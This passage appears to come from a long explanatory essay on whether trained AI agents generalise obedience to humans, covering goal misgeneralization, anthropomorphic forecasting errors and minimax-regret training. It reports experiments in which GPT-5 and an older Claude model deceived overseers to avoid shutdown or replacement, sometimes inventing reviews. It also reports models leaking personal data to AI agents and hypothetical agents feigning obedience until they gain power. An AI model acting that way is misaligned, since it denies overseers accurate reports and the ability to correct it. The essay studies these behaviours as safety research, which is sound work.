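An informal experiment with GPT-5 tested honesty instead. GPT-5 played Alex, an AI team leader at a fictional analytics firm. Alex's long-term goal was to keep its team and the company running successfully. Alex could see from private data that it had mistakenly cleared a warning flag that would have prevented a problem at the firm. An overseer was reviewing the incident, and if Alex told the truth, the firm might shut it down or reduce its responsibilities.

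GPT-5 deceived a human overseer in 56% of runs and an AI overseer in 94%.

One explanation is that GPT-5 expected an AI overseer to be easier to fool. The experimenter tried to rule this out by making clear that the overseer would believe the report and act on it immediately, with no audit. Another explanation is that GPT-5 writes more impersonally to an AI, and that the language model classifying the transcripts misclassified this as evasion. To test this, the experimenter kept the AI overseer and added a director, who told Alex about the review but took no part in it. GPT-5 deceived the overseer in 29 of 50 runs (58%) when the director was human and in 45 of 50 (90%) when the director was an AI. If the director's identity made no difference, a gap this large would be very unlikely ($p \approx 0.0003$).

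GPT-5 reported to the same AI overseer in both cases, so its honesty seems to have depended on whether a human was ultimately in charge. This is slightly strange, because a company presumably has humans at the top whoever the director is. The two cases differed in whether the text drew attention to one.

GPT-5 also deceived the two kinds of overseer differently. With a human overseer, it left out the flag or wrote as though the work had gone out automatically. With an AI overseer, about half of its deceptive reports went further, for example by inventing a review. This comparison is based on about 20 transcripts for each kind of overseer, and the experimenter devised the categories while reading them. The result was similar in a second scenario, which compared a human manager with an automated review system and let Alex inflate its team's performance figures to avoid replacement.

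The evidence is thin, since it comes from a forum post about one model and two scenarios, both of which gave the model a reason to protect itself. The experimenter couldn't get a usable result from newer models because they too often recognised that they were being tested. An older Claude model lied in at least 95% of runs with both human and AI overseers, which left almost no room for a difference between the two. GPT-5 was more honest with a human overseer than with an AI one, but it still deceived the human more often than not.

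### Telling an AI more than a person

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, found that models can also disclose more to an AI than to a human. They tested four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model a file of invented personal records and a policy on disclosing them, then requested information, such as everything on file about a patient. They used a single sentence to tell the model whether the recipient was a human user or an automated agent in a chain of AI systems.

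Averaged over the four models, 83.3% of answers to humans and 94.8% of answers to AI agents leaked personal data. Both rates are high because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke leaks. With more ordinary requests, the models leaked data 12% of the time. When the models had to answer in JSON, a structured format that programs use to exchange data, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% for humans and 83.1% for AI agents.

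El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested whether the models were responding to an AI or just to a technical setting. They added a third recipient, a human software engineer with an ID code and a data-processing job much like the AI agent's. GPT-4o disclosed an average of 4.2 items to an ordinary human user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the AI agent. The difference between the engineer and the agent was not statistically reliable, so a large part of the effect may be unrelated to the recipient being an AI. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest gap in the main experiment, 68% against 91%, but showed no reliable difference in the more controlled follow-up.

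These results don't necessarily contradict PowerBench, where models gave AI agents less help, because the AI agents in the two experiments were doing different things. In PowerBench, an AI agent asked for help with its own plan, whereas here the agent was part of a system that apparently needed the data to do its job. A model could be wary of the first and cooperate with the second without having any general attitude to AI systems.

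The privacy result is closer to the GPT-5 result. In both, a safeguard that the model applied to some extent with people became weaker when the other party was an AI. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, because models are taught caution in conversations with humans and may learn to be careful with humans in particular. The researchers did not test this by changing the training. If they are right, something similar to what Ngo feared has already happened on a small scale, in that a disposition formed with one kind of partner has carried over only partly to another.

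### Whose opinion a model adopts

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied how much weight models give to other parties' views. They asked eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. They then showed each model a position it had not preferred and said that this was the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as persuaded if it now gave that position a higher probability than its original choice.

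The user influenced the three older models more than another AI did. GPT-4o adopted the position in 44% of trials when it came from the user and in 17% when it came from another AI. The figures were 61% and 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 100% and 61% for Qwen-2.5. All three were at least as likely to adopt a position presented as their own as one from the user. The source made much less difference in the five newer models. For example, GPT-5.4's adoption rates for its own supposed answer and another AI's differed by only 5 percentage points.

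This evidence is about judgement rather than obedience, and it doesn't distinguish between two of the rules that Ngo's worker might have learned. The user gives the instructions and is presumably also human, so a model that gives the user more weight may be responding to the user's role or to the fact that the user is human. PowerBench separates these explanations better, because the human and the AI agent both occupy the user's role. The GPT-5 experiment does too, because the overseer has the same job in every version.

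Wang and Koch also found that other AI systems can strongly influence a model when they agree with each other. They had a model give its view, then showed it the views of three copies of itself. Most of the more capable models held their position when two of the three copies disagreed, but some gave way when all three disagreed. When all three disagreed, the more capable models ended with less than a 50% probability on their original answer in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two less capable models. The study did not include human peers for comparison.

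### Changing what a model has read about people

The experiments described so far changed only the prompt, so they can't establish where the differences come from. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed the training instead. They wrote four collections of articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI assistants, and trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3-32B on each. The collections described the same tasks but gave users different motives. In the prosocial collection most users wanted to help others, and in the antisocial one most wanted to exploit them. In the third, users pursued legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth they just wanted to finish the task.

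The researchers then had the models play a trust game, in which a player starts with \$10 and chooses how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner decides how much to return. When the models had no information about the partner's past behaviour, those trained on the antisocial documents sent less to unfamiliar people and to users of AI assistants than those trained on the prosocial documents. The difference was smaller when the partner was an AI agent.

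The distrust was mainly of people. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the partner had returned very little, the antisocial models sent an average of \$0.08 to a person but \$7.19 to a random device with the same record. When the record showed generous returns, they sent \$7.30 to a person in general but only \$3.70 to a user of an AI assistant, the group the documents had described. The prosocial models sent about \$8.60 to each.

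Training can therefore make a model's behaviour depend on the kind of party it is dealing with. The effect spread from the group in the documents to people in general and, more weakly, to AI agents, much as Brown and Young's maze agents came to value objects that shared features with their training goal. If obedience spreads similarly, a worker trained with artificial planners might obey humans to some extent, depending on how closely its network associates humans with planners.

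Kumar and colleagues measured trust rather than obedience, though, and their models read about people instead of working with them. Some results also differed between models. When the researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the antisocial version again sent less to an unfamiliar person than the prosocial version did (\$1.10 against \$3.40). But the prosocial version sent more than the antisocial one to the random device with the bad record, the reverse of the result with Qwen.

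### Conflicting orders and developers' rules

None of these experiments made a model choose between conflicting orders from a human and an AI. The GPT-5 experiment came closest because the human director and the AI overseer were both present, but they didn't give conflicting orders.

Some evidence shows how models handle conflicting instructions in general. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The model's initial instructions included a regulation that favoured certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Pressure from managers and employees caused large failures, even though the regulation remained in the instructions. Okamoto and colleagues also cite earlier work by Wallace and colleagues, who found that language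 models often fail to prioritise instructions correctly by level of authority.

This suggests that developers couldn't settle a conflict between a human and an AI just by writing down which one takes priority. It also makes such conflicts hard to interpret, because a model that sides with a human manager against an AI assistant may be responding only to their roles. A fair test would also have to include an AI manager and a human assistant.

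Developers may want models to treat some AI requesters differently. Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's constitution, which says its Claude models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a similar rule against eroding civic participation. These rules concern what the requester is trying to do, but a model that follows them could reasonably regard an AI agent's bid for power as less legitimate than a person's. Martorell and colleagues note that one could argue for such a bias.

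GPT-5's lies are harder to defend. People appoint an AI overseer to get reports they can rely on, so a model that deceives the overseer also deceives them. Similarly, a company that puts one AI system in charge of several others would want them to follow that system's legitimate instructions. In the terms of the earlier table, the company would want them to obey whoever holds the planner role, and a model that refused only because the planner was an AI would have learned the wrong rule.

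### The reverse of Ngo's case

Ngo imagined agents that trained with artificial instruction-givers and later met humans. Today's language models have mostly started with humans. They learned from text that people wrote, and developers shaped their conduct mainly around human users. These experiments therefore support part of his worry, that an agent's behaviour can depend on whether the other party is human, but they don't show that training with artificial instruction-givers would make an agent obey only those instruction-givers.

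Whether obedience learned in simulation would carry over to humans depends partly on why current models treat human and AI instruction-givers differently. If El Yagoubi and colleagues are right that a model's safeguards depend on the kind of partner it practised with, then a model that practised mostly with AI systems might apply weaker safeguards to people. But the difference could also come from pretraining, since people write a great deal about why it is wrong to deceive other people and tell many stories about untrustworthy machines. A model that absorbed these attitudes might keep treating humans with more care even if all its later partners were artificial. Changing only the prompt could not distinguish these explanations, because both predict that current models will respond to whether the instruction-giver is labelled human or AI.

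Changing a partner's label also differs from actually changing the partner. An AI system would probably write differently from a person, reply faster and send more structured messages, and the JSON result suggests that format alone can remove most of the label's effect. Labels can also be false. Martorell and colleagues point out that if models refuse AI agents more often, those agents have an incentive to pose as humans.

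Simulated users pose as humans, so a model trained with them gets a lot of practice with artificial partners but is rarely told that they are artificial. This may work much like training with people if the model's behaviour depends on whether it classifies the other party as human. But if its behaviour depends on how the other party writes, a real person's writing may still differ from what it was trained on.

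## Why people predict learned goals badly

Nobody has yet put a worker trained entirely by artificial planners under a human manager, so any claim that it will obey her is a forecast. Ngo warned that such forecasts tend to go wrong in a particular way, drawing on an argument by Yudkowsky (2008). In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky tried to explain why serious biologists had expected animals to behave as a considerate person would.

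### From a preference to a prediction

People faced with a problem go more or less directly to options that rank high by their own preferences, because listing and sorting every possible solution would take far too long. Yudkowsky imagines a tribe that expects to run short of food. Somebody might propose that each couple stop at one child until the shortage is over. Nobody proposes hopping everywhere on one leg, or that all couples have as many children as they can and then eat each other's, especially the girls. That last idea never occurs to anyone, so nobody has to reject it.

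Natural selection can favour different options from the ones people rank highest. Genes that leave more copies of themselves become more common, so genes for breeding freely and eating the neighbours' young would quickly replace genes for restraint, even though people rank restraint higher. The two seem about equally simple as mutations, so there is no reason to expect restraint to appear first.

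An outcome that a person readily thinks of reflects their preferences and is very weak evidence of what a different process will do. Someone who predicts it anyway has ranked the possibilities by their own wishes and picked one near the top.

Few people openly assume that evolution works the way they do. A biologist who is told that it doesn't will usually keep his conclusion and find a reason why the same outcome would also increase reproductive fitness. Yudkowsky thinks people have an instinct for this kind of argument because they descend from those who could persuade a tribe that its interests matched their own, and because sincere believers persuade better. Such arguments can persuade a tribe, but they have no effect on natural selection.

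Some readers doubted the part about sincerity. One pointed out that research on deception has found that most people detect lies at about the rate of chance, so an honest believer may have little advantage over a liar. This weakens the explanation of where the habit came from, but the rest of the argument depends only on people having the habit.

Another reader objected that humans had found the ugly solution, since societies short of resources have often enslaved their neighbours and kept them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that the solution wouldn't occur to his readers and hadn't occurred to the biologists, not that no human would think of it. He added that what people call anthropomorphism is usually the narrower assumption that everything works like the rich modern societies they know. Most people who forecast how AI agents will behave also come from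 such societies, where staff find it normal for a new manager to take over the old one's authority on the first day.

### Foxes that leave some rabbits

According to Yudkowsky's earlier essay *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and other biologists before 1966 mistakenly believed that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. *Levels of Selection* (Sinervo, 1997) sets out Wynne-Edwards's reasoning. A group that strips its food supply dies out, while a group whose members hold back is more likely to survive. If holding back has a genetic basis, it can spread through the survival of whole groups, a process called group selection, even though individuals that hold back have fewer offspring.

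The trouble is that unrestrained foxes eat the rabbits the others have spared, raise more cubs, and so make their own genes more common within the group. Sinervo adds that individuals reproduce much faster than groups die out, which gives the unrestrained foxes plenty of time to take over.

Group selection isn't impossible, and there is a condition for when restraint can spread:

$$\frac{C}{B} < F_{ST}.$$

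Here $C$ is what an animal loses by restraint, $B$ is what its neighbours gain, and $F_{ST}$ measures how closely related an average animal is to the neighbours that benefit. Suppose a fox that holds back raises one fewer surviving cub, and the spared rabbits let its neighbours raise four more between them. Then $C/B$ is 0.25, so restraint spreads only if $F_{ST}$ is above 0.25, meaning the neighbours are more closely related than half-siblings. If the foxes wander and mix until $F_{ST}$ is 0.05, the gene for restraint gains only $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ of a cub for each cub lost. It would then spread only if the neighbours gained more than 20 cubs for each one lost.

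*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* also describes a simulation in which altruism survived only under narrow conditions. Altruism reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists were twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, each group had 25 members, and animals from other groups replaced 20% of those that died. Altruists and selfish animals coexisted under these favorable conditions, but the altruists disappeared when the group size rose to 50 or the fitness loss to 6%. Observations showed that real predators do not restrain their breeding and that their populations crash regularly.

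Biologists have not abandoned group selection. Goodnight (2005), in *Multilevel selection*, argues that the right-hand side of the condition is better understood as the share of variation that lies between groups, which many things besides kinship can increase. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* reports that most biologists consider the classical version improbable in nature, because it requires small groups of close relatives that die out completely and rarely exchange members, but that the debate continues. The early group selectionists' mistake was overconfidence. They had a mechanism that could work in principle, but they did not check whether it would produce the result they expected.

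### What Wade's beetles did

About ten years later, Michael Wade created the rare conditions in a laboratory. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he selected whole populations of flour beetles instead of individual beetles. Every 37 days, in one treatment, he bred the next round from the populations with the most adults, and in another, from those with the fewest. A control series showed the effect of selection among individuals alone. After nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014).

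*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes an experiment in which selection for small populations produced adults that ate eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Group selectionists would have expected the selection to produce restraint. Goldsby and colleagues also say that cannibalism was higher where small populations had the advantage.

Wade's own results are more complicated. He found that changes in fecundity, development time, body weight and cannibalism all helped to explain the differences in population size. On average, the populations selected for small size did at least as well as the controls on every trait he expected to affect population size, which was puzzling because they contained far fewer adults. He found the explanation by looking at each population separately. They had stayed small in different ways, some because they were more cannibalistic than the controls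 and others because they took longer to develop or were less fertile. Nothing in these results seems to support the detail about female larvae.

Lower fertility, the outcome closest to what the group selectionists had hoped for, did appear in some populations, although a beetle that lays fewer eggs isn't necessarily making a sacrifice. Someone who had read Yudkowsky first and predicted cannibalism in every population would also have been wrong. One of his readers accused him of predicting a theory's downfall after the event. The accusation is partly fair, since he calls the cannibalism obvious in retrospect.

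The untidy version arguably supports his argument better than the neat one, in which selection could produce only one, ugly outcome. In fact several outcomes were possible. The biologists thought of one, and the way they arrived at it didn't make it more likely than the others. Another surprise was that the control populations shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 without any selection for small size. Wade attributed this to selection among individuals, the same force that was supposed to make unrestrained populations grow until they ran out of food.

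### "It obeys planners, and we are planners"

An optimist might predict that Ngo's worker will obey the human manager on the building site. The optimist would reason that the worker obeys its planners, and that the manager is a planner because a planner is whoever directs the work.

The second sentence is doubtful because "whoever directs the work" is only one of the descriptions that fit the training record. People settle on it because it matters to them. In a human workplace, a new manager may have a different accent, handwriting and way of giving orders, and the staff treat these as irrelevant to whether she is in charge. Someone who predicts that the worker will ignore such differences too is relying on a human's sense of which differences matter.

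Brown and Young's maze agents generalised by shape when trained on a red cross but by colour when trained on a red diamond. Most people would see the two goals as the same kind of object and have no reason to expect a different rule for each. The worker's network can generalise just as oddly.

The rationalising step is harder to spot, because the reasons people give can be quite good. When somebody points out that the worker may not classify people the way humans do, an optimist can reply that the broad rule of obedience is simpler. This argument has some merit, particularly for a pretrained network. One way to check whether it is a rationalisation is to see if the person also accepts it when the conclusion is unwelcome. "Obey any message in the trained format" is also a very simple rule, and a worker that learned it would obey any stranger who copied the format. If simplicity is a reason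 to expect obedience to the manager, it is also a reason to worry about the stranger. Someone who mentions simplicity only when it favours obedience to the manager had probably already decided what to conclude.

The worker differs from the foxes in an important way, though. Restraint reduced a fox's reproductive success, so natural selection worked against it, and a biologist could have found that out beforehand with the right inequality. Training pushes the worker neither towards obeying humans nor away from it. Mathematics and then observation refuted the hopeful forecast about foxes, whereas the hopeful forecast about the worker only lacks support, which is a smaller fault.

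### Expecting rebellion is no better

Ngo's warning is sometimes taken as a reason to expect disobedience, but it can't be one. Let $H$ be the claim that the worker will obey humans, and let $f$ be the fact that people find $H$ natural and expect it. If people would have expected it whether or not it was true, then $P(f \mid H) = P(f \mid \text{not } H)$, and by Bayes' theorem

$$P(H \mid f) = P(H).$$

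The feeling that obedience is obvious should not change anyone's estimate of how likely it is. Someone who put the chance of obedience at 40% on other grounds should not raise it to 90% because obedience feels obvious, or lower it to 10% because that feeling has been exposed as a bias. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* makes the same point by noting that a very stupid person saying the sun is shining does not make it dark out. People should in principle be able to weigh the evidence for an idea however it was suggested, but in practice they weigh it after they have become attached to the answer.

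Pessimists can make the same mistake by assuming that a worker ordered about by 1,000 planners would come to resent it and turn on its masters once free. People resent being ordered about because they evolved in groups where status affected how well they lived and how many children they had. Nothing in Ngo's simulation corresponds to this, unless the training tasks happen to reward something like it. If a worker ignores the human manager because its learned goal covers only artificial agents, it is not rebelling and has no hostility towards her, just as the keys-and-chests agent had none towards chests.

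Some pessimistic forecasts don't depend on the agent having human feelings. In Ngo's example, an agent acts obedient until it has more power. This assumes only that the agent has some other goal and can work out that power would help achieve it. Power is useful for a wide range of goals, so the argument would hold even for a mind with no emotions. But the agent must still have learned a competing goal, and people who think they know which goal it will be are guessing.

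One reader asked how anyone could overcome the bias if everybody had it. Yudkowsky replied that engineers still manage to build bridges that stay up. They want their bridges to stand as much as anyone wants an AI to be obedient, but their theory is exact enough that their wishes don't change its predictions. He concluded that people should look for a similarly exact theory of safe AI and discard vague optimistic arguments in the meantime. No such theory exists for how trained networks generalise, so forecasters have to rely on comparisons, and they disagree about which comparison is right.

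### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

Ngo repeatedly drew on human evolution to support both his fear that deep motives would survive later training and his hope that the right environment would make agents docile. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that we can learn almost nothing about AI from such comparisons. He mainly disputes a different claim, that AI systems will suddenly gain abilities much faster than their developers can keep them safe, but he extends the objection to learned goals.

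Pope points out that evolution trains brains only indirectly, by shaping the genes that determine how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then does its own learning over a lifetime. Assuming a conservative two updates per second, he calculates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Almost all the learning therefore happens in this inner process, whose rewards don't include genetic fitness, so it is unsurprising that people end up caring about other things. No sensible developer would build an AI this way, with an unsupervised inner learner that gets a billion times more training than the outer process.

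Pope also denies that modern humans are an example of a system trained in one environment and then used in another, because a person born today learns from scratch in today's world. Ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs of the same design on different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently.

Most of this seems right, and it weakens Ngo's analogies considerably. It affects his hopes as much as his fears, since the pressures that supposedly made humans docile worked through the same two-level process. But Yudkowsky's argument still holds, because he uses evolution as an example of people wrongly predicting the results of a process unlike themselves, not as a model of AI training. The biologists he describes could have made the same error about any unfamiliar process.

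Pope's distinction also poses a problem for optimists, because the worker would train in one environment and then act in another with the same network. Trained networks, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, provide direct evidence about that situation, and we can interpret it without referring to evolution. Pope says that predictions about AI should rest mainly on evidence from AI.

His own principle for such predictions is that, to a first approximation, training a model to perform some action in some circumstance makes it more likely to perform similar actions in similar circumstances. This is a sensible starting point, and it explains why the sphere-following agent also followed a human. But it doesn't settle the building site case, because the prediction depends on whether a human manager counts as similar to a software planner, and the network may group situations differently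 than we do.

Goodnight's beetle experiments resemble the case of a worker that is obedient only among its old planners, but beetles and neural networks change by different mechanisms, so the experiments give no reason to think that the worker would lose its obedience in the same way. Goodnight describes selecting pairs of beetle species that lived together, with population size as one of the selected traits. The selected communities changed as intended. When he gave one of the selected species a new partner from an unselected strain, the change in population size vanished, because it had depended on the particular partners that had evolved together.

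### Assistants built from human text

A second objection applies to language models. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* defines the error as using one's own brain to predict something whose causal structure is so different that there is "no license" to expect a match. This definition allows for cases where the match is better. A language model has learned to reproduce what people write, including how they reason, what they want and how they respond to orders, so predicting it by imagining a person may be more reasonable than it was with foxes.

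Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this into the persona selection model. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to portray many characters, because predicting text often requires working out what sort of person wrote it. Later training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. If they are right, people should often be able to predict what the assistant will do in a new situation by using ordinary human psychology. They can ask what sort of character would have behaved as the assistant did in training, and what that character would do in the new situation.

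If they are right, we would ask what kind of character faithfully carries out the orders of 1,000 software planners, rather than which features of those planners the worker's network happened to detect. The most familiar candidate is a conscientious assistant, who in nearly everything people have written also listens to the humans in charge. That is a reason for optimism that did not apply to Ngo's original agents.

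This reason has limits, because more than one imaginable character fits the record. A loyal member of a machine organisation who regards humans as outsiders would also obey every planner, and science fiction contains many such characters. If we expect the conscientious assistant because we would prefer it to the loyal machine, we repeat the original mistake in a new form. Long reinforcement learning might also teach the network habits that don't belong to any character in its training text. The more of its behaviour comes from this training, which rewards finished tasks, the weaker the case for treating it as a person in a story.

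Some evidence suggests that the approach is partly right. GPT-5 deceived a human overseer less often than an AI one, and a person might well feel worse about lying to another person. A skeptic could object that this explanation came after the result. If GPT-5 had lied more to humans, one could have explained that as loyalty to other AIs, since people also side with their own kind. The approach can explain either result, so it hasn't predicted anything yet.

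### Forecasts written down in advance

In 2023, Alex Turner and his collaborators tested how well people predict learned goals. They used one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. Before publishing their analysis, they asked readers to predict what the agent would do when the cheese was elsewhere and which features of a maze would influence its behavior.

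The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Its choice depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese, even though it had to walk around the walls. A person who wanted cheese would care about the length of the walk. The natural question, whether the agent "really" wanted the cheese or the corner, didn't allow for an agent that sometimes went for one and sometimes the other. A forecast that the worker either will or won't obey humans could fail in the same way if the worker obeys the manager when she stands near a terminal but ignores her when she calls from across the site.

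The best-known forecasting failure for language models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure computer code without telling the user. When asked eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Another model, trained on the same insecure code but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class, rarely gave them.

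Before releasing these results, the team asked other researchers to rate a long list of possible findings, with the real ones mixed in, by how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility towards humans. They thought about AI behaviour professionally, and the experiment used a well-known model and an ordinary training method.

This case offers some support to both sides of the argument about human-like reasoning. The persona selection model explains the result well, since someone who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's code is probably malicious in other ways, while writing flawed code for a security class implies nothing bad about the author. But the researchers in the survey had the same intuitions about malicious people, and most did not use them to predict the result correctly. The intuitions helped the researchers once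 they knew the result. Supporters of the model could make a better case by using it to predict the results of new experiments and recording how often it is right.

Forecasts based on measurements of the network have done somewhat better. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues identified patterns of activity inside language models that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and making things up. They measured how strongly a set of training examples pointed towards one of these patterns, and could then predict to a useful degree how much fine-tuning on those examples would shift the trait. Brown and Young's model of their maze agents' preferences worked similarly. In both cases the researchers measured what the network treats as similar instead of relying on their own judgement of similarity.

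Such methods are limited because someone must first decide what to measure. Chen and colleagues could track malice because they had thought of it. Nobody has published a similar measurement for obeying artificial agents but not people, and a designer who finds that possibility far-fetched is unlikely to develop one.

The written record is also too small and too selective to show how often people's predictions are wrong. Researchers publicise surprising generalisation more than the ordinary kind, and nobody surveys people's predictions about obvious cases, such as whether a model trained on French answers will reply in French. Pope expects safety training to carry over well to models with new capabilities, but he thinks it very important to check. He suggests picking a safety technique and a capability improvement at random, combining them, and measuring how much of the safety effect remains.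 Random choice would avoid the bias towards surprising cases. In a similar test for obedience, researchers would choose the new instruction-givers at random from a broad range, including people, and record everyone's predictions beforehand.

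## How much contact with humans training would need

If forecasts about the worker are unreliable, designers can try to do without them by using Ngo's remedy, adversarial training that includes humans in a small minority of episodes. Whether so few episodes are enough depends on how much reward a worker loses by ignoring the humans it meets and on how small a loss the training can detect.

### A loss too small to notice

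Suppose a share $a$ of training episodes has a human instruction-giver, and the rest have artificial planners. In each human episode, a worker whose goal is "obey artificial agents" earns $d$ less reward than an obedient worker. In all the other episodes the two earn the same, so the proxy goal loses $a \times d$ on average. No training process finds the best possible behaviour exactly. If it can stop anywhere within $e$ of the best average reward, it cannot rule out the proxy goal when

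$$a\,d \le e.$$

Suppose humans take part in one episode in a thousand, so $a$ is 0.1%. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the worker gets nothing when it ignores a human, so $d$ is 1. Training is accurate to within $e = 0.01$. The proxy goal then loses 0.001 on average, a tenth of the loss that training could miss. To rule out the proxy goal, designers would need humans in more than $e/d = 1\%$ of episodes, over ten times as many.

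That assumes the largest possible loss. A worker that ignores the human but builds what its planners usually wanted might lose only 0.1 per episode with a human, and humans would then have to take part in more than 10% of episodes. Even if humans take part often enough to rule out a worker that always ignores them, one that ignores them only some of the time could still pass. For example, with the largest possible loss and humans in 2% of episodes, always ignoring them loses 0.02 on average, which is too much to overlook, but ignoring them a third of the time loses only about 0.007.

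For the rule "obey whoever can penalise the worker", $d$ is zero because the humans in training can also penalise the worker, so no number of human episodes will count against that rule.

Designers could raise $d$ instead of $a$. In an earlier post, Ngo suggested a large penalty for disobeying humans. If the penalty were 20 instead of 1, disobeying humans who appeared in 0.1% of episodes would produce an average loss of 0.02. This approach would require little contact with humans, but the worker would meet very few people and might learn to obey only people like them. Training might also become less accurate, since a handful of episodes would dominate the results.

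The inequality shows when training leaves the proxy goal possible, but the worker won't necessarily learn that goal in those cases. For example, a pretrained worker with a broad concept of an instruction-giver might obey humans even if $a$ were zero.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at the end of every level ran past it when it was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues measured how much variation in training it takes to change this learned goal. They trained a series of agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. With random placement in just 2% of levels, agents missed the coin and ran to the end far less often, and larger shares helped further.

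Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within a stretch at the right-hand end. Agents trained with coins throughout the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level. An agent trained with the coin in a fixed position earned nearly the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident.

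This is encouraging for Ngo's remedy, because a modest amount of variation affected the agents' behavior well outside the range they had seen. Training with a few humans, or with some planners that behave rather like humans, might similarly be enough. However, designers can't count on a little variation being enough, since the maze agents stopped heading for the corner only when the cheese's position had varied widely.

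Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows what happens when training contains some distinguishing situations, but too few. In a small grid, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward themselves. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. When the researchers ran it for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

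The first agent had collected some apples in training, and nobody had rewarded it for a shield, so its experience contained the information it needed to learn the intended goal. But it learned a goal somewhere between that one and "always prefer shields". Similarly, a worker that meets a few humans in training could learn to obey them only some of the time.

### Training on the worst cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the share-of-episodes calculation and proposes a way around it.

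They call each complete set-up of the environment a level, written $\theta$. For a maze, this means the walls, the starting point and the position of the cheese. A policy $\pi$ is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Its expected value $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the total reward it earns in a level on average, with later rewards counting for less. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

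$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Standard training looks for a policy with the highest average value over a fixed mix of levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of those levels where the intended goal and the proxy goal require different actions, and suppose training reaches the best average to within $\varepsilon$. The first theorem covers rewards between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly afterwards. If a share $\beta$ of the later levels separates the two goals, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than $C$ in each of them, this policy falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible result. The proof uses an agent that follows the proxy goal everywhere. In training, it loses nothing in levels where the goals require the same actions and at most 1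 in each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' alternative is to minimise regret in the worst case instead of on average. In symbols, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any mix of the available levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over that mix. In practice, a second program called the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

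A worker that ignores humans has no regret in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and a regret of 1 in the other, which involves a human. Its average regret is 0.001, which may be too small for training to correct, but its worst-case regret is 1. Once the adversary finds the episode with a human, it can fill the training with similar episodes, raising their share $a$ from 0.1% towards 100% until the worker changes its behaviour.

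According to the second theorem, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible reward after training, whatever the new mix of levels. The adversary could have chosen this mix, so the agent's regret there can't exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret is zero, because an agent that can see which level it is in can do the best thing in each. The converse also holds, so only a policy of this kind stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best under every possible shift.

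It matters that the adversary looks for high regret, not just low reward. A human might order the worker to lift a beam with a crane that has no power. An obedient worker and a disobedient one would both earn nothing, so neither would have any regret and the episode couldn't teach obedience. An adversary that looked for low reward would keep choosing episodes like this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training with such an adversary can leave a proxy goal in place.

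The guarantee weakens when the agent can't tell which level it is in. If the worker can't tell the manager from a stranger imitating her, it will make a mistake with one of them whether it obeys both or ignores both, so some regret is unavoidable. The agent also has no incentive to reduce its regret in easier levels below the minimum it can reach in the hardest ones, so it may do worse than it could on the actual building site.

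### Where the search fell short

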